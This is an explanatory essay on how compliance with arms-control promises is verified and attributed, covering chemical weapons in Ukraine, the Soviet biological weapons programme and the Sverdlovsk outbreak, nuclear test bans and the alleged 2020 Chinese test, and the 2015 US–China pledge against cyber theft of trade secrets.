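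The laboratory results make it very likely that somebody released CS in those trenches. The case that Russia did so thousands of times depends more on Ukrainian records and Western intelligence. That case is strong, because the gas turned up in Ukrainian positions and fits a tactic that Western intelligence services describe, but the total of 14,000 comes from only one side in the war. The diplomatic penalties have been light so far. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council (UNN, 2026).

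### A battlefield cloud and a single poisoning

An army that uses gas as a routine tactic gives its enemy many chances to prove that it did. Suppose only one grenade in a thousand leaves a sample that reaches a trustworthy laboratory. Fourteen thousand grenades would then produce about fourteen samples, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in a million. A poisoner who acts once gives investigators a single chance, and may also control the body, the doctors and the death certificate.

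Chemical weapons that are harder to detect can be easier to attribute. Chlorine and CS are easy to recognise, but almost anyone can get them, so investigators in Syria had to reconstruct a helicopter flight to work out who was responsible. Novichok is easy to miss because few hospitals would think of testing for it, but once a laboratory has found it, its rarity leaves few suspects.

Both battlefield use and covert poisoning are hard to punish. The victim of a battlefield attack is usually an organised enemy with a strong motive to respond, but since 1997 the convention has barred its members from responding in kind, and the victim's allies may not want to join the war. The victim of a poisoning may be a single dissident whose own government is the suspect. Other countries can expel diplomats and impose sanctions, but they also have other interests in their relations with the state responsible,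 which is why Iklé doubted that violators would be punished.

The known poisonings are also unrepresentative. Investigators solved the Salisbury case with the help of cameras and a surviving victim, and they learned what was in Navalny's body because he reached Berlin in 2020 and because someone carried samples out of Russia after his death. If a poisoner used a common substance on a victim with no friends abroad, the death certificate would probably give heart failure as the cause, and nobody knows how many such deaths there have been.

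## The Soviet biological weapons programme under the 1972 ban

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of germ weapons in war but, as with gas, left its members free to make them. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American germ weapons without asking any other country to do the same. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the biological programme to defensive research. The United States lost little by this. Nixon's advisers regarded germ weapons as slow and dependent on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons. A cheap means of mass killing would mostly have helped countries without nuclear weapons.

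The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans all its members from making or keeping germ weapons. It allows germs and toxins only in types and quantities that a peaceful purpose can justify. It provided for no inspections and created no permanent organisation. A member that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

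Unlike a no-use pledge, the convention bans possession, but finding germs or the equipment to grow them settles very little.

### Why a fermenter reveals so little

Whether work with microbes breaks the 1972 convention depends on what people intend to do with the product. A fermenter, a steel tank in which microbes multiply in warm broth, can make vaccine, antibiotics or anthrax. Even finding anthrax in the building doesn't prove a violation, because a vaccine maker may need the live germ, and a laboratory that tests gas masks may have good reason to spray it into the air.

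A state can also keep a few frozen vials and an idle factory instead of a stockpile that inspectors could count. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a trillion descendants after twenty hours, if the food lasts. Staff can sterilise a tank before inspectors arrive. The biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, concludes that nobody can verify this treaty as accurately and reliably as the nuclear treaties.

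### Biopreparat

Soviet work on germ weapons began as early as 1928, according to NDU Press (2023). The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then enlarged its programme. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) includes a memorandum from State Department files that draws on the accounts of former participants. According to these accounts, Moscow began to engineer germs that were more resistant to antibiotics in the early 1970s. At about the same time, it started moving weapons research into civilian institutes under a directorate called Biopreparat.

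Biopreparat also did real medical work, so its institutes could answer many of a visitor's questions honestly. CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, lists an institute for bacteria at Obolensk, one for viruses at Koltsovo and one in Leningrad that worked on peptides and formulations. The defence ministry ran its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and tested weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later defected, put its staff at roughly 30,000. In a war, one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, a capacity that no vaccine programme could explain.

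With no inspectors, the chance of detection depended on spies, accidents and defectors.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. The story was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep had died of it that spring. Foreign investigators could not check the story because the city was closed to them and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

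American intelligence agencies soon blamed an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. They were right, but much of their evidence was wrong. Unofficial estimates of the dead ran as high as 2,000. In a memorandum, the CIA called it suspicious that the army had handled the outbreak almost alone, but later investigators found that soldiers had played little part in the medical response. The analysts also thought that inhaled anthrax killed within days, so they explained nearly two months of deaths by assuming a second wave of victims who had eaten contaminated beef.

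Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time advocate of banning germ weapons, reviewed the Sverdlovsk evidence at the CIA's request and doubted it. In 1988, after Soviet doctors had presented their case in the United States, he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". He had also helped discredit another American accusation, that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain". The samples turned out to be bee droppings. Wampler and Blanton think this false accusation probably hardened his doubts about the one over Sverdlovsk, which was true.

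Meselson finally gained access to Sverdlovsk in 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) had to reconstruct the epidemic without the hospital records. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with survivors or their families, to learn where each patient had been before falling ill.

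The team knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, lived and worked, and marked where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of the marked locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther out, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

The date of exposure was inferred from five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area but had attended classes for army reservists inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Tainted meat could hardly have produced cases that followed the path of one day's wind. The study also showed that a single exposure could explain the later cases, because the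 most common delay between exposure and illness was nine or ten days and the longest was about six weeks.

This proved that the anthrax came from Compound 19, but not that the compound was making weapons. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine, which the convention permits, so the size of the leak mattered. Meselson and colleagues estimated it at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The range is wide because nobody knows how few spores can kill. On one assumption, nine inhaled spores would kill 2 per cent of the people exposed, which was the death rate in a ceramics workshop downwind. On another, the release would have to be 150 times larger. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had put the leak at up to ten kilograms, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure.

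Alibek later said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Other participants in the programme blamed maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter. This testimony is stronger evidence of a violation than the epidemiology is, but the map of victims is much better evidence of where the anthrax came from.

### What the defectors added

Western knowledge of the programme as a whole grew slowly and unevenly.

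| Date | New evidence in the West | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Émigré rumours of 40 to 60 deaths in Sverdlovsk | The CIA saw too little evidence of an illegal store |
| 1980 | Satellite images, intercepts, second-hand reports from doctors | The DIA suspected an illegal store but could not confirm weapons production |
| 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik's defection | Civilian institutes were doing weapons research |
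| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin's admission, Alibek's defection | The Soviet Union had broken the convention on a vast scale |
| 1994 | Meselson's epidemiology | The Sverdlovsk anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 |
| 1995 | An American team's visit to Stepnogorsk | The size of the anthrax plant |

Pasechnik, who had directed Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, defected to Britain while on a trip to France. He could explain the institutes' purpose, which satellite photographs could not reveal. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites, knowing from Pasechnik what to ask. Alibek, one of their hosts, left for the United States the following year and described the whole organisation. The Reagan administration's accusations turned out to have understated the programme, although many scientists had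 thought them exaggerated.

The delay shows how little a government can rely on leaks. If only a tenth of Biopreparat's 30,000 people understood its purpose, about 3,000 people knew the secret, yet it took some fifteen years for one senior scientist, Pasechnik, to defect. Most of them could not travel, and the KGB watched those who could. An open society would probably leak sooner, so the same promise is easier to believe from a country where employees can talk to journalists.

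### The visits of the 1990s

Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. In April he decreed that Russia would respect the convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another. Teams visited civilian laboratories and factories on both sides, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites. Russia kept its defence ministry's institutes closed and pressed for wider access in the West. By the mid-1990s the visits had gradually stopped.

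David Kelly, a British weapons expert who took part in the process, thought it had been a "significant achievement" in documenting Soviet violations up to 1991, but that it had also "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for what it had done. In 1998 a general in the Russian defence ministry was again denying that Compound 19 had caused the epidemic.

### Why an honest country may be unable to prove its innocence

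Some veterans of the Soviet programme later said they had believed the United States was cheating too. Alibek wrote in his memoir that he assumed there was a secret American programme until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation. He saw former weapons buildings derelict or converted to other work, and concluded that Nixon had been sincere in renouncing biological weapons. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that said the opposite.

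American deception may have encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to give Moscow false evidence of such a programme.

People who spent their careers on forbidden weapons have a reason to say they thought the other side had them. Soviet biologists had also promised the leadership new weapons from genetic engineering, which was a motive to expand the programme regardless of what the Americans were doing. Many of the scientists probably did believe that the Americans had such weapons, but the officials who wanted the delegation's report to contradict what it had seen seem more likely to have made the claim because it was useful to them.

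Even someone who sincerely doubted that the Americans were complying would have been hard to reassure through inspections. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are cheating, and that inspectors catch a guilty site one time in five and never accuse an innocent one. A visit that finds nothing should lower his estimate only to 44 per cent. Five such visits would lower it to about 25 per cent, but only if each gave the inspectors an independent chance of catching a guilty site, because a government that moved the work before every visit would pass all five.

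Defensive research makes the problem worse, because it can look like preparation for an attack. The Russian general who denied the Sverdlovsk accident admitted that a workshop there had built copies of American germ bombs, and said that the army needed them to learn how a germ cloud spreads. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the American government gave much the same explanation. The American explanation is easier to believe, because no defector or deadly outbreak contradicts it. But a Russian analyst who already distrusted the United States could draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

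In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and it called a formal meeting of the convention's members. The meeting ended without agreement on whether the charges had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). *Biological Weapons Convention: In the Crosshairs of Geopolitical Tensions* reports that Russia then complained that it had not received "exhaustive answers". Russia produced no good evidence, but it could repeat this complaint indefinitely because no answer about a laboratory can be exhaustive.

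### The protocol that failed in 2001

In the 1990s the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a *protocol*, an additional treaty to check compliance. By 2001 the group's chairman had a full draft, under which members would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another member made a serious accusation. That July the United States rejected the draft and said amendments could not make it acceptable.

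The American negotiators argued that the protocol would not detect cheating, because a state could leave its weapons laboratory off the list or clean up before the inspectors came. Supporters replied that the draft was meant to make cheating riskier and harder, and that nobody expected it to prove that a state was complying. A cheat would have to keep a false story consistent across declarations, staff and equipment for years. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat's sites support both sides. The visitors found things that vaccine work could not explain, but a defector had told them where to go.

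The United States also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against germ attack, an example of the transparency–security trade-off. Supporters pointed out that the draft let the host limit what inspectors saw, and that the chemical industry was already subject to inspections. The United States also objected that the protocol would weaken export controls on dangerous equipment, though governments would have kept the right to refuse a sale.

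The American objection that inspections could miss violations had some merit, but it was a weak reason to prefer no checks at all. In the small model, a pact between patient rivals needed a detection rate of only 0.11, which even unreliable inspections might achieve. The concern that inspections would expose secrets was more serious, especially as some of the defensive projects would have been embarrassing to explain. Critics also noted that the United States had pressed for weaker visits during the talks and then objected that the result was weak.

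### Where the talks stand in 2026

The members did not return to verification until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, at least informally. On verification, though, the draft mainly proposes another working group to discuss possible measures. American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. The group works by consensus, so any of these countries can block the result. When the last session opened in Geneva on 7 December, delegates were still discussing how to proceed on verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. A review conference in 2027 will consider whatever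 the group produces.

President Donald Trump had seemed to reverse American policy on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) urged members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. Few details were available. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes the event that American officials held in Geneva that December to explain the idea. They suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research and watch supply chains. The under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, raised verification measures in his last paragraph and did not connect them with AI. The speakers avoided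 a question from someone at a non-governmental organisation about how the system would keep the members' confidence.

AI might still help with part of verification. A model that compares declarations with trade records could flag a vaccine factory that buys far more growth medium than its sales explain. Inspectors would then have to visit the factory to find out why, and the treaty's members have not agreed to allow such visits.

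## Nuclear test bans and explosions too small to detect

The Biological Weapons Convention covers far more than its members can check. In 1963, by contrast, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban only the nuclear tests that they could detect from outside each other's territory.

A test ban is close to a no-use pledge because each side keeps its bombs and test sites and promises only not to set off explosions. A cheater mainly learns whether a new design works.

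### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had alarmed people far from the test sites. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to assess whether a test ban could be policed. They proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land, which they thought could identify explosions down to about five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated a treaty.

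The scientists' estimate soon looked optimistic. New American data suggested that more earthquakes would resemble a test of a given size than the scientists had assumed, and in 1959 American physicists calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle the explosion. In February 1960 President Eisenhower proposed exempting underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75 from the treaty. The Soviet Union agreed, provided that everyone voluntarily refrained from those smaller tests too. The two sides were still arguing about inspections in May, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and the summit that might have settled the dispute collapsed.

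The moratorium ended with a public announcement rather than a hidden test. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union said it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion ever made. Such a series takes months to prepare, and the United States needed until the following April to begin its own atmospheric series. Even a perfect network of seismometers would have given no warning of the Soviet tests, because there was nothing for it to record until the first explosion.

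### Leaving out what nobody could check

By early 1963 the dispute over underground tests was about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven at the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three because he suspected that inspectors would spy. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests and banning only those in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test without inspections because wind carries the debris across borders, where their aircraft can collect it.

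The three governments stopped testing in the open air, but they tested underground more than ever. The treaty greatly benefited public health but did little to slow the arms race.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions near this limit were easy to detect, but each side had to measure the other's accurately to check compliance. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating stalled the treaty in the US Senate. Much of the suspicion came from a calibration error. Rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

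### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compression waves that move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce much stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave. They also estimate the depth of the event, since most earthquakes start far deeper than any tunnel, and compare the recording with earlier ones from the same area.

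This works well when the signal is strong. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 tremor occurred close to Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in Xinjiang. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its waves resembled those of past earthquakes in the region more than those of past Chinese tests. When the signal is very weak, background noise may hide the shear waves, and perhaps only one station will record anything useful.

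A cheater can weaken the signal further by *decoupling*, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands into empty space before it reaches the wall, so it pushes on the rock less violently. According to the US National Academies' 2012 conclusions, summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the best result on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, the factor would be 20 to 40. The Academies also thought that a cheater would have trouble predicting how much the cavity would weaken the signal. Radioactive gas may also leak out through cracks and reveal an explosion that seismometers missed (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

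### A promise of zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its negotiators took the ban to cover any test that starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. *Subcritical* experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction, remain legal. A limit of zero is clear and avoids the disputes over measurement that followed the 1974 treaty, but it is far below the smallest explosion that instruments in another country can reliably detect.

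The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for waves from explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were operating. According to the CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026), the designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and better technology has since lowered the limit to about half a kiloton. The network detected all six North Korean tests, the last of them in 2017, and no government has declared a test since.

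Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, has not always been careful about this limit. He said in an October 2025 statement that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). Rudaw reported that in April 2026 he admitted he was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes. The limit also varies by location. Liang cites two experts at an American weapons laboratory who think that, at known test sites, recordings of old explosions could help the network detect new ones of a few tonnes.

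The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States. Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that signatories, including all three great powers, still have a legal duty not to act against the treaty's purpose. But nobody can use its on-site inspections until it is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an inspection, whereas a challenge inspection for chemical weapons needs no such approval.

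### The events of 22 June 2020

According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the United States has for years accused Russia of conducting very small tests that produced a chain reaction, and it repeated the charge in its April 2025 compliance report. The 2025 report did not mention Chinese tests. In earlier reports, the United States had raised concerns about activity at Lop Nur but did not say that China had broken the ban.

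On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

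On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. A Chinese ambassador, Li Song, cited this in rejecting the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Eleven days later, after further questions from the press, the CTBTO (2026) said in a second statement that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below 500 tonnes, and Floyd said that the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible because a network can record a tremor without identifying its cause, so the first statement did not clear China.

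Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the seismic event's magnitude at 2.75 and said there was very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, was more cautious. He told NPR, in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, that the ratio of the waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible.

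JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, gives NORSAR's estimate of the size as 3 to 15 tonnes. If the tremor came from an explosion muffled in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield was between 60 and 600 tonnes, which would fit the American account, but if it was a small earthquake, there was no explosion.

Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov's automatic search of the network's data from 21 to 23 June found 30 weak signals resembling known events in a wide area around Lop Nur. Twenty of them occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which suggests mining and other industry. The alleged test, at 9:18, falls within those hours, but this is weak evidence that it was a quarry blast, because a government hiding a test might well choose a time when the quarries are busy.

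Satellite pictures are also inconclusive. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test on that day, but a small explosion in a finished tunnel might not change anything on the surface.

China would have as much trouble proving its innocence as the biologists in the previous section. If it opened a tunnel at Lop Nur, the United States could say the test had happened in a different one. The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Rusten places both more than 100 kilometres from the edge of the old test site. The treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across, so a single inspection could not cover both points. The United States may have evidence from intercepted messages or human sources that would settle the matter, but publishing it could expose how it was obtained.

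### Do tests this small matter?

Supporters of the 1996 treaty have long argued that a test too small to detect is also too small to matter much. The strength of this argument depends on the yield and who is testing. According to the National Academies' report, tests below 100 tonnes would be useful for checking a weapon's safety and for developing simple low-yield devices. Between 100 tonnes and a kiloton, a state could pursue better designs. The network's detection limit of 500 tonnes is in the middle of that range, and muffling raises the limit further, so a state that cheated carefully might learn something of military value.

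The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China has more to learn from another one. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Yeaw said the alleged test was meant to improve China's ability to fight a nuclear war. He offered no public evidence about its purpose, and a single small explosion would probably not have achieved much. A serious programme would need a series of tests, and each one would add to the risk of detection. If each muffled test had a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of at least one detection in ten tests would be about 40 per cent.

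Small secret tests therefore probably bring a real but modest gain. Suspicion may do more damage than the tests. DiNanno suggested that Chinese testing had prompted Trump's order, KRDO reported, and President Putin responded to the order by telling his military to prepare options for resuming Russian tests. Yet Rusten argues that China would gain more than the United States or Russia from a return to open testing, because it has the least data. If so, abandoning the pact, the usual punishment for breaking one, would reward the suspected cheater. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests by September 2026, though the association's director thought the White House was still exploring them.

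### Checks inside the test sites

All three great powers still work at their old test sites, and innocent work there can look suspicious. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The purpose was to get better at detecting such tests, but Russia and others had already questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024.

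In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. The detectors would measure neutrons to show whether a chain reaction had taken place. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, they could do this without revealing much about the weapon. They would cover only the experiments that a government declared, so they would miss a secret test in another tunnel.

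CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first. These visits would not show what happens in the tunnels at Lop Nur, but they might make it easier to agree on visits to the tunnels. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

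## The 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding whose central promise was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage (White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015). The understanding had no legal force and no inspectors.

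Whether a theft breaks this promise depends on its purpose. Suppose Chinese hackers copy the designs of an American fighter's engine. China has kept its promise if its air force studies the designs to learn how the aircraft performs, but has broken it if a state-owned manufacturer gets them to improve its own products. The malware and the stolen files may be identical in both cases, because the difference lies in how the files are used after the theft. A security firm that identifies a break-in therefore still has to find out what the thief wanted the files for, whereas a seismologist who identifies a nuclear test has found a breach, since a test is forbidden whatever its purpose.

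Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, points out that neither leader said how to distinguish stealing trade secrets from spying for national security. Both tacitly accepted that hacking for national security would continue. Burke still regards the promise as an advance, because no Chinese leader had previously recognised the distinction.

The word "knowingly" left another gap. According to *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (Obama administration, 2015), Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people, and Obama replied that he completely understood. Some of China's hackers were contractors, whose work a government can more easily deny knowing about.

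The promise also required much more of China than of the United States. Obama said the United States did not steal secrets for its companies, so by his account it had nothing to stop doing. American agencies did spy on foreign companies, including the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, but they said they did so for national security. China's main gain was that Obama held back the sanctions he had been preparing.

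### How investigators identify a hacker

Hackers usually reach a victim through other computers they have taken over, so the address in the victim's records may belong to a small business that knows nothing about the attack. Investigators therefore look for habits, because a group tends to reuse its code, passwords and servers and to work office hours in its own time zone. A single mistake, such as checking a personal email account from a server used in attacks, can link years of break-ins to one person.

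A careful intruder can fake any of these clues, for instance by using another group's tools. Faking all of them for years is much harder, so attribution gets easier as a group breaks into more networks.

This gave private security firms an advantage. Each victim sees only its own break-in, but a firm with many clients may meet the same group of hackers dozens of times. Weedon (2015) said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that one such firm, FireEye, had 3,100 customers in 67 countries. Firms can also publish evidence from their clients' networks without exposing a spy or an intercepted phone call, a risk governments are often unwilling to take.

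In 2010 the security firm Mandiant wrote that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved in the hacking it saw. After hundreds more investigations, Mandiant (2013) concluded that the groups responsible worked mainly from China and that the government knew about them. It traced the most prolific group, which it called APT1, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army in Shanghai. Mandiant had recorded about 1,900 logins by APT1 to the servers the group used for attacks, and 97 per cent came from a Shanghai address and a computer set to simplified Chinese. China called the accusation unfounded.

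Tracing a break-in to an army unit does not show why the army did it. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the same unit with stealing from companies including U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Westinghouse. The timing of some thefts suggested a commercial purpose. According to the indictment, one of the officers stole designs from Westinghouse while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company about building power plants.

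### The threat of sanctions

The five officers were in China, beyond the reach of an American court. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. By late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese firms. On 16 September, nine days before the announcement with Xi, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

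Obama kept the threat of sanctions after he had the promise. He told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?"

The two governments agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline. Segal reports in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the talks took place in December 2015 and June 2016 and that the hotline was working by August. But the talks were meant to review how promptly each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. They showed neither side what the other's hacking units were doing, so American intelligence agencies and private firms had to judge from outside whether China was keeping its promise.

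### Fewer break-ins, but from 2014

The best public evidence comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted the networks these groups were active in each month from early 2013, using its own investigations and its monitoring of clients' networks. Segal reports that the count fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. SecurityWeek puts the total at 262 successful attacks, 182 of them on American targets.

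FireEye could see only part of the internet, and which part depended on who its customers were. Its monthly figure also includes compromises already under way, so an intruder who stayed for six months presumably counts in all six. If companies had started removing intruders faster, the figure would have fallen even if the number of break-ins had not. Still, Sanger (2016) reports in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's conclusions.

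Chinese economic cyber-espionage in the United States began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It fell most steeply in the summer of 2015, just before the summit, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Break-ins stayed rare in the months after it | Most of the fall came earlier |
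| American pressure | The fall began soon after the indictments and steepened as sanctions approached | Xi was reforming the army at the same time, so timing alone cannot separate the two |
| Anti-corruption campaign | From 2013 Xi pursued officials who used state resources for private ends | Nobody outside China knows how much of the hacking was private business |
| Military reorganisation | Central control leaves less room for uncoordinated raids | The new force that took over military hacking dates only from 31 December 2015 |
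| Better concealment | American officials saw fewer but more focused attacks | Hackers would have had to hide more than five in six of the break-ins that FireEye used to see |

Several of these causes probably worked together. Xi had his own reasons to stop officers from raiding foreign companies on the side, and the threat of sanctions gave him a reason to promise publicly what he was already partly doing. The promise may also have reduced thefts before he made it, since a burst of them that summer would have spoiled the summit. A promise that serves the promiser's own interests is credible, but only while it continues to serve them.

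China's hackers kept working. Segal cites a report by the Russian security firm Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. China had kept the people and the tools, and could use them against American companies again at any time.

### Did China break its promise?

The first accusation came within a month. In October 2015 the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter the networks of seven American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the summit. CrowdStrike's software had blocked them, so the firm could only infer from the choice of victims that the hackers wanted trade secrets.

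FireEye found that Chinese groups had hacked at least two American companies in 2016. The intruders had installed back doors that would let them return later, but FireEye saw no sign that they had taken any data. Both companies had government contracts, and a FireEye analyst, Laura Galante, told Reuters that the hackers might have been looking for a way to get military or government secrets. The promise allowed that kind of spying. A senior American official said that summer that the government was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant.

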